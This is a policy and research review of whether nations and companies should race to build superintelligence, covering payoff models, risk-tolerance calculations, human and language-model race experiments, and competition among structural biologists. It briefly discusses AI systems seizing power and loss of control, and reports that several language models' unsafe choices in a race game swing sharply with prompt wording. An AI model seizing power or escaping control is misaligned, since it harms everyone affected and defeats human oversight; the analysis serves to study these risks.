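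Delaying superintelligence could also lead to many deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the number of people who die every day at about 170,000, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of deaths that it could have prevented.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the advice to race:

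- AGI is feasible soon.
- Controlling it while rivals don't brings a decisive advantage.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is racing or soon will.

They grant much of this for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They use "racing" to mean letting speed drive one's decisions, which goes further than keeping pace. Two sides that only matched each other would have no reason to accelerate, but each has to guess the other's speed, and a side that overestimates it will speed up.

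### Four payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. The last column adds how likely the rival must be to hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never enough |
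| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never enough |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Never enough |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Above 1/3 |

They say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row. It is no longer strictly dominant there, but a side still never does worse by racing than by holding back. The advice changes only in the last row, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers. Someone who doubts that the United States and China can cooperate could accept the first two changes and still favor racing.

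The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but the ranking is disputable. In all four tables, a country does better in a race between two sides than as the only one to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but then set this aside. If they had scored mutual racing at −1 in the third row, restraint would have been the better choice at any level of trust short of certainty, without any help from cooperation.

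### How a race adds to the danger

They lower the value of mutual racing because they see at least five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI system could seize power, or whoever controls it could misuse it. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. Rapid change could cause one disruption after another until societies collapse. Or people could gradually hand over control to AI systems because everyone who doesn't falls behind.

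Solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, would remove only the danger that a system seizes power. If each of the five dangers carried an independent 3% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 14%, and perfect alignment would lower it only to 11%. The reduction might be even smaller, because a system that reliably obeys would also obey a tyrant. Reducing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and new habits, which faster computers can't speed up by much.

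Racing also undermines safety research. A developer tests a system partly to find out whether it is becoming too capable to handle safely, but the test is of little use if the developer can't stop when the answer is yes. Safety research does need capable systems, but racing gives researchers less time with each one. If racing doubles the speed of progress, they have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

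Rendall and colleagues say the three main risks of an AI race are losing it, war and loss of control. AI might help a country find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave the enemy unsure that it could retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find these weapons. But a government that fears a first strike may fire sooner in a crisis even if its weapons would survive one, so the danger doesn't depend entirely on whether he is right.

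Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race could undermine liberal democracy. An American government with the power to overwhelm every foreign army could also overwhelm its own citizens. This is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to win in order to keep the world free.

In an ordinary arms race one of the competitors can win, but Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that AI itself may win this one, so rushing can be the losing move. She compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go first. The comparison is a good reply to the argument that a careful developer should lead, but it assumes that everyone can share the riches. If the first to arrive can keep the others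 off the shore, people have a better reason to run.

### What winning is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Being one step ahead may not be enough; a country might need to be at, say, level 30 while its rival is still at level 15.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reach a similar conclusion from history in *Engines of Power* (2021), which compares AI with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, with uses throughout the economy. Ding and Dafoe think a country is rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, because an army needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and somebody has to build them. On this view, advantage comes mainly from spreading a technology through factories and armed forces, so a country that invents it a year later can still come out ahead. If this is right,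 a government that wants to keep pace should worry less about which laboratory has the best model.

However, electricity may be a poor guide to a technology that can do research. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises the philosopher's view that a laboratory one year behind stays about one year behind while progress is steady, but that AI systems able to improve themselves could put the first laboratory many effective years ahead. A 15-level advantage takes a 15-month lead if developers climb one level a month, but only a 15-day lead if they climb one a day. But progress at that speed would make it much harder for anyone to stay in control, and a country gains no decisive advantage from a system it doesn't control.

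Rivals can also erase a lead by stealing the leader's models. AI companies are thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. If a rival can copy a model soon after it is finished, the leader can't dominate anyone and can't count on using its lead to work on safety. Theft therefore weakens both Aschenbrenner's argument and the case for fearing domination.

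### Whether racing makes rivals race

The remaining reply is that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race between governments to reach AGI, because states were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and many developers published their models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that there was one. The United States had allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under conditions, and China wasn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it was trying to reach superintelligence first.

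The qualification "at least in public" matters because governments have badly misjudged rivals before, and a secret Chinese programme would look much the same from outside. But China would find an American crash programme hard to ignore, whatever China is doing now.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they call unrealistic. In that case, the expected loss from a shared disaster is the same whether or not the country races, so they leave the strongest argument for racing unanswered. In practice a country is never certain what its rival will do, and has to judge how much its own speed changes the rival's.

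A state can also try to stop a rival by other means. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they warn that an attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war. They also argue that chips and algorithms would keep improving until a project no longer needed a data centre large enough for an enemy to find. They prefer agreements with inspections, and penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

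Sharing safety research requires much less trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to align AI has good reason to tell everyone. It could do this without slowing its own AI development.

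### Why racers may underweight catastrophe

Racers might weigh all this correctly and still go ahead. But there are at least four reasons to expect even intelligent, well-meaning racers to give catastrophe too little weight.

Most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the country or company that took the risk. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, so if everybody died, an American government that counted only its own citizens would count one death in 24. A company's own people would bear an even smaller share of the loss. Most people don't much care whether Meta beats Microsoft, as Grace points out, but the companies' researchers and investors may care a great deal.

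Competitors also have no reason to count losses beyond their own ruin. Suppose a company worth 100 can release a system early, with a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of a disaster that bankrupts it and costs everyone else 10,000. Its expected gain is 18 and its expected loss is 10, so it goes ahead, even though the expected loss to everyone else is 1,000. Governments can reason the same way. If officials consider defeat as bad as death, they may accept a high risk of extinction to avoid it, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red.

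*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Better safety techniques may therefore fail to make the world safer. If humanity should accept at most 3% and a selfish developer accepts up to 20%, the developer would wait at a risk of 30% but launch if a new technique cut it to 15%.

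Rare events are hard to learn from. After 20 launches without a disaster, the risk per launch could still be as high as 14%, since at that risk 20 safe launches in a row would happen about one time in 20. Rendall and colleagues see the same problem with nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail. Experts who calculate a risk instead of waiting for experience can also be wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb were, but they could correct their mistake because they survived it.

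Safety tests give developers limited information about risk. In one of Bostrom's models, a system whose true risk is 10% passes a test 90% of the time, and one whose risk is 20% passes 80% of the time. If those risks stay the same, the safer system passes five tests in a row 59% of the time and the more dangerous one 33%. Five passes are therefore only weak evidence about which system a developer has.

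Finally, the most optimistic competitor sets the pace. Suppose five developers each judge whether a project is safe, and the project is in fact dangerous. If each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

This is called the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't require anyone to be reckless or selfish, and it gets worse as more developers join. With ten developers, the chance is 89%. If three of the five had to agree to the project, the chance would be only 6%.

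Real developers' mistakes are less independent than this, and if they all made the same ones, the chance would stay at 20%. But 20% may be too low for some developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A developer who thinks a project is safe when most of its competitors don't should take their doubts as evidence that it may be wrong, but a race gives it a strong reason to use their hesitation to get ahead.

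### How much risk prosperity is worth

If racers can't be trusted to set the level of risk, someone else has to say what level is acceptable. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates that level for a planner who wants to maximise human welfare. Because the planner has no rival, the calculation shows what AI is worth but doesn't show whether to hurry.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but brings a yearly chance δ of extinction. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. The planner should keep using the AI until

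*v* = *g*/δ.

People value their lives more as they get richer, so *v* rises over time. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, *g*/δ is 10, and the planner stops when *v* has risen from 6 to 10. With a risk of 2% a year, *g*/δ is 5, and the planner never starts.

How long *v* takes to reach 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accepts a 33% chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance.

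In the 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones also considers a single gamble in which all the danger comes when people adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

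The middle row shows why curvature matters. When γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. Rising from 6 to 7 gains one seventh of the maximum, which would justify a risk of about 14%. The planner accepts only half that risk because ordinary growth would bring some of the gain anyway.

Longer lives don't run into this limit. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones counts the second century as fully as the first, apart from discounting. This gain alone justifies a risk of 25%. So the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth, unless γ is close to 1.

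Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, Jones lowers the discount rate and finds that the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would destroy more value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. This is partly because the birth rate stays constant in the model while the death rate falls, so the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person as a benefit. Someone who values making people happy, but sees no benefit in adding happy people to the population, would reject that result.

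The planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view could justify lower limits. He leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds that option and, since a correction in August 2025, recommends a pause in some cases.

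### How long to wait

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die of something. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it increases expected lifespan if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

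(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. Bostrom doesn't call 97% acceptable, and he goes on to more complicated models. But the figure is a useful starting point for seeing which assumptions matter. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life, and ρ a discount rate added to his formula, the break-even risk is

1 − *q*₀(*m*₁ + ρ) / [*q*₁(*m*₀ + ρ)].

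| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% |
| 60 years, no discounting | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good | 72% |

A discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, more than halves the acceptable risk, because it makes the later centuries worth almost nothing today. Risk aversion about length of life has much less effect. The value he uses, 0.26 from health economics, lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. Someone with that preference would choose a coin flip between dying today and living another 102 years over a certain 40 more years. Many people would refuse that gamble, and the acceptable risk for them is lower.

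Developers can delay launching superintelligence without giving it up, so the useful comparison is between a year of delay and the risk it removes. A year's delay means about 62 million deaths if superintelligence would have prevented all of them from its first day. With just over 8 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk means about 82 million expected deaths. Delay is therefore worth it as long as each year lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

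Suppose the catastrophic risk starts at 10% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains every year. The first year removes 1 percentage point, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and the fourth 0.73. If a reduction of 0.81 points justifies a year's delay but 0.73 doesn't, the best delay is three years. In Bostrom's models, too, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

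These answers change completely if future generations count. Almost the only downside of delay is then the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, people should wait as long as each year of delay lowers the catastrophic risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the same example, that means waiting 22 years. Bostrom says in the introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he leaves this perspective for future work.

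In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse its ethical perspective all things considered, but thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more plausible view. His reply seems fair, since governments do care more about living citizens than about people who may exist in a thousand years, and the old and the sick have a real interest in speed.

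Even from this perspective, Bostrom's work gives limited support to racing. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the system to study. A developer with a rival one month behind can't pause that long without losing its lead, unless the rival pauses too. Speed therefore defeats the plan if it uses up the trust or the lead that the pause depends on.

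### Domination as a tail risk

Neither Jones nor Bostrom includes a rival that might dominate the world. Leaving it out is unfair to the case for keeping pace, because domination is a tail risk too. Suppose racing lowers the chance of domination by *d* and raises the chance of extinction by Δ. If domination is *e* times as bad as extinction, then racing is worth the risk, other things being equal, when

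*ed* > Δ.

Suppose racing makes domination 10 percentage points less likely. Someone who thinks domination is half as bad as extinction should then accept up to 5 extra points of extinction risk, while someone who thinks it is a tenth as bad should accept at most 1.

People who agree on every probability can therefore give opposite advice. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may think life under a foreign tyranny is much better than death. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, the comparison depends on how long the tyranny would last, because a century of it would be a small loss compared with extinction, but permanent tyranny might be nearly as bad. People who aren't citizens of either rival may see little difference between being dominated by one or the other, so for them *d* could be close to zero.

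Fear of domination is also prone to some of the same errors as optimism about safety. Nobody has seen a country gain a decisive advantage from AI, and the most alarmed competitor can start a race just as the most optimistic one can launch a dangerous system. If two governments each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the other is racing, there is a 36% chance that at least one will make that mistake. The other may then actually have to race.

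## Experiments and field studies of competitors who trade care for speed

The reasons given so far for expecting racers to underweight catastrophe are based on their incentives. Researchers have also studied how people behave when they compete, in an online game about an AI race and in structural biology, where rival teams try to determine the structures of the same proteins. Neither is close to a race for AGI, but both show what people do when being careful slows them down.

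### A race between paid strangers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished, 27 failed a test of the rules, and most of the rest ran out of time. Each person who finished got £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 based on how they played.

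Each player ran one of two companies in a race. In every round, both companies simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. After each round, players saw both companies' choices, progress and accumulated risk. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize.

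Unsafe choices carried a risk only at the end of the race, and only for the winner. A winner that had made the unsafe choice in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all its earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. If it had made that choice in half the rounds, it faced half that risk.

The table shows the points a player could expect to earn if each company kept to one choice throughout. The last column shows how often people chose unsafe from the second round onwards.

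| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10%, a player earns more from unsafe development whatever its rival does. At 60% and 90%, players face a trust dilemma. At 60%, a player should choose safe development only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will too, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough. Yet people chose unsafe development just as often at 90% as at 60%.

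Some of their unsafe moves made sense, because the rules let them switch between safe and unsafe. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the prize by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move carries a risk of only 10% even in the 90% version, and it raises the expected payoff from 59 points to 99. But a winner who chose unsafe 56% of the time in the 90% version had a 50% chance of losing everything, which is much more risk than it took to get half a step ahead.

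### What the players responded to

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that people's attitudes to risk would affect how safely they played. Neither prediction held. The difference between 60% and 90% was only 0.03 of a standard deviation. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked each person before the race to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 points and 70. Using the same data, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, calculate a correlation of −0.015 between that choice and unsafe play.

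People did play less safely in the 10% version, by about 8 percentage points, or a third of a standard deviation. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this version after seeing the first results and ran it later than the others. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

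The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that raises the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 70%. Players who opened with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to choose unsafe later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. After a round in which both companies were safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). If a player's own last move was unsafe, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. This may be partly because unsafe moves put players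 ahead. Winners chose unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

Even the tendency to copy a rival is somewhat uncertain. In the main analysis, a player who had just chosen safe had 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe if its rival had chosen unsafe. In another analysis that gives each pair of players its own baseline, the odds are only 1.3 times as high (*p* = 0.057). This figure may be too low, since a pair can have a high baseline because the two players provoked each other. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing on new players. The experiment also didn't assign leads at random, and every participant had a rival, so it can't show that rivalry itself makes people careless.

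Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. When players in the model respond strongly to earnings, they choose unsafe 98% of the time at 60% risk and 2% at 90%. The people in the experiment did not behave this way. The version of the model that fits them best assumes that earnings hardly matter, so a player who compares two strategies copies the one that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time. The people in this experiment therefore seem to have paid more attention to their rival than to how much they were likely to lose by playing unsafe.

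### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported how seven language models played this game compared with people. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself.

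Over the first five rounds, people made the unsafe choice 56% of the time. Four models made it less often: GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%). The three Gemini models made it more often, between 73% and 83% of the time. The models also differed in how their rates of unsafe choices changed with the maximum risk.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
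|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at high risk. This policy earns the most if both companies have to make the same choice throughout. At 10% risk, the unsafe choice earns 61 points and the safe one 59, while at 90% the safe choice earns 59 and the unsafe one 7. But Claude Opus 5 was playing against a copy of itself, the easiest rival to trust, while the people in the original experiment were playing against strangers. The comparison doesn't test how Claude Opus 5 would treat a person or a different model.

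People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of 760 players' races into 11 recurring patterns. People produced all 11, whereas all of Claude Opus 5's races and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two. GPT-5.4-nano's average was only two points below the human average, but it did not play like a person. Pham and colleagues estimate that the rival's last move accounts for 7% of what predicts the model's choices, compared with 48% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%, though it played unsafely far less often than they did.

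In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. In theoretical models, more competitors make a race more dangerous, but unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies here. These results are not a good test of that prediction, because the payoffs in each round also change with the number of companies, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. As the falling-behind account predicts, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk. Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably reflects the same problem as in the human data, where careless players had already moved into the lead.

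The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's play depended on which letter meant "safe". They don't report these tests for the seven models in the main comparison. Claude Opus 5 would very likely have done better, since it is far more capable, but five of the seven come from their makers' cheaper ranges.

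### If AI systems advise competitors

For anyone who takes advice from an AI system, the most relevant result is that the prompt easily changed the models' behaviour. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the executive from very averse to risk to very fond of it, unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk made almost no difference to their choices. A chief executive who wants an adviser that favours speed can therefore get one by changing a sentence in the prompt, and a model's default caution offers little protection against this.

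Competitors who used the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. That would weaken the unilateralist's curse by lowering the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead, but it would raise the chance that all of them do.

A competitor could also exploit an adviser it knew to be cautious whatever the rival did, since a company that always plays safe against an unsafe rival expects 5 points. GPT-5-nano was slightly safer at 10% risk than at 90%, although at 10% a company does better by playing unsafe, whatever its rival does. Many people in the experiment answered an unsafe move with one of their own, which made them harder to exploit but also more likely to turn one careless move into a race in which both sides are careless.

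This evidence is suggestive at most. A model advising a real company would have much more information than these prompts contained, and managers could ignore its advice.

### What the games leave out

In these games, only the winner suffers the setback. In the 90% version, a player whose rival is always unsafe does best by playing safe once and unsafe from then on. This keeps the player half a step behind and earns about 17 points, compared with an expected 7 if the player drew level and shared the risk. In a shared catastrophe, the follower would also lose everything, so staying behind would offer no protection.

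Participants in the experiment are therefore more like a company that risks its own bankruptcy than one that risks everybody's life. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. A shared risk might make people more careful because an accident would also hurt their rival, or it might make them less careful because their own restraint couldn't keep them safe. Fernández Domingos and Han chose a private risk to isolate individual incentives, and they list the absence of collective harm among the limitations.

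The stakes were also tiny, since the prize was worth £2 and a player who lost it still had the fixed payment. Someone who gambles with £2 might be very careful with a company. Players couldn't talk, make promises, sign an agreement or punish each other after the race. But the game made restraint easier than in real life in one way, because every player saw exactly what their rival had just done.

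The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, gave Han a grant for this research. The report of the experiment shows no sign of bias in the data and plainly states that both registered predictions failed. The emphasis on falling behind is harder to justify.

### Contested proteins

Structural biologists compete for things that matter to them much more than £2. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein ask whether competition to publish first makes the biologists' work worse. Charles Darwin raised the same worry when he complained that naming a species after whoever described it first put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

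To test it, Hill and Stein needed to know how important a protein looked before anyone solved its structure. They predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts available at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. They also needed to know how long each project took. As Clancy explains, scientists report when they take a sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays, so the Protein Data Bank shows when serious work on a structure was under way. The data bank also contains standard measures of quality, such as resolution, which depends on the smallest distance the data can distinguish and not on how scientists write up their work.

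Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. Teams were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to race each other on the more important proteins. They finished those structures more than two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, the typical structure of a more important protein was worse than about three-quarters of the structures of less important ones.

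### How they separate rivalry from difficulty

Hill and Stein measured complexity directly and controlled for it, in case important proteins are harder to solve, and the results barely changed. They also looked at human proteins, which attract more competition than those of other organisms. In their 2024 draft, human proteins are slightly less complex on average, yet their structures are still more than 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality, which difficulty can't easily explain.

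Their next comparison uses structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins so that later work is easier. These groups care less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for both kinds of scientist. So if quality falls more steeply from the least to the most important proteins among other scientists, the extra fall would be due to competition. Hill and Stein do find a steeper fall among the scientists who compete.

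This comparison works only if difficulty affects both groups equally. Structural-genomics groups might have better equipment for awkward proteins, and the effect of that equipment would then look like an effect of competition. So Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, in which they described projects to researchers in several fields and randomly varied how much competition each project faced. When researchers believed that competition was intense, they said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is the only design here that randomizes competition itself. It records what people say they would do, but their answers agree with what structural biologists actually did, and the two results together are strong evidence that rivalry causes some of the haste.

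Other teams eventually solved many of the same proteins again, and the later structures recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure nearly always takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, or roughly 19,000 to 55,000 repeated experiments. In return, important structures were available about two months earlier, and some of them may have been useful in that time even at lower quality. This trade-off would be very different if a careless first attempt could prevent a second.

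### What coming second costs

Scientists have reason to race for priority only if losing hurts them. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measure that harm by comparing pairs of teams that had independently finished the same structure. Each team had uploaded its structure to the Protein Data Bank before the other's became public, so neither could copy the other's entry or abandon the project after seeing it. Hill and Stein count the team whose structure was released first as the winner.

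Ideally, chance alone would decide the winner, because better teams might win more often and also attract more citations for other reasons, which would make losing look worse than it is. Hill and Stein found that the outcome was very hard to predict from the teams' observable characteristics. Unknown laboratories beat famous ones, and vice versa. They also used a statistical method that selects which of many background characteristics to control for. The result isn't quite as reliable as a randomised experiment, but much more reliable than a comparison of successful and unsuccessful scientists.

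| | Measured | What structural biologists expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing after submission | 3% | 27% |
| Chance that the losing paper still appears | 85% | 67% |
| Loss of citations | 21% | 59% |

The losing paper got 21% fewer citations than the winning one, which was still about 44% of the two teams' total, so the race was far from winner-take-all. Most of the penalty came from appearing in a less prestigious journal. Among papers in the same journal, losers got only 4% fewer citations. Being beaten did more harm to careers. Over the following years, beaten scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, with a loss of 34% for novices and 16% for veterans.

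Structural biologists overestimated the citations they would lose to competitors by a factor of roughly 25. They expected to lose about 16% (a 27% chance of losing the race multiplied by a 59% loss of citations), but the measured figures imply 0.6% (3% multiplied by 21%). "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

The 21% applies only to teams that had already finished. Teams beaten earlier, after collecting data but before uploading a structure, took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten later, partly because they added new structures and analysis to make up for being second. Leading journals rarely if ever accepted a paper submitted after another team had published the same result. Some of the scientists' fear may come from knowing colleagues who were beaten at that earlier stage. But the survey question was specifically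 about being beaten after submission, and Hill and Stein found that the answers were still too pessimistic compared with the most similar real cases.

Reputation also affected who got the credit. When a famous laboratory beat an obscure one, it got 65% of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a famous one got only 46%. So the teams with the best reputations lose the least by coming second. If that also holds for AI companies, the market leaders have less to lose by delaying a release than newer companies do. It is much less clear that this would hold for AGI, because if the first to build it gained a decisive advantage, little would be left for whoever came second.

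### Role-played races

Strategic simulation games let competitors negotiate, unlike the online game and the biology. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the governments and companies that are developing advanced AI, and they can invest in safety, spy on each other or make agreements. Facilitators decide what follows from each team's actions. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They report that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams reached international agreements, but these were often hard to keep.

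Evidence from these games is weaker than the other two kinds. The game's designers decide how dangerous AI is, and the facilitators decide whether a particular gamble fails. If the rules give reckless development a 30% chance of disaster, many reckless games will end in disaster, but that reflects only what the designers believed. Players often have a professional interest in AI policy and may have come expecting a lesson about races. The facilitators also drew on their memories of 43 games rather than a systematic count, and striking games are easier to remember than dull ones.

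The actions players attempt are more informative than how their games end. When a team proposes inspections, or breaks an agreement because it suspects a rival of cheating, we learn that people under pressure think of doing so. Designers could learn a lot more by running the same scenario many times and deciding at random whether teams can inspect each other. They could then compare how long agreements lasted in each version. This would show whether inspections help, at least among people playing a game, and would depend less on any one facilitator's judgement.

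### Where the designs agree

In all three settings, people's beliefs about their rivals influenced how careful they were. When online players saw a rival make an unsafe move, they tended to respond in kind. The biologists couldn't see their rivals, so they greatly overestimated how many they had and hurried. In Intelligence Rising, teams could agree to hold back, but the agreements came under strain. It is reassuring that such different methods gave similar results, although only Hill and Stein's evidence comes from people with a lot at stake.

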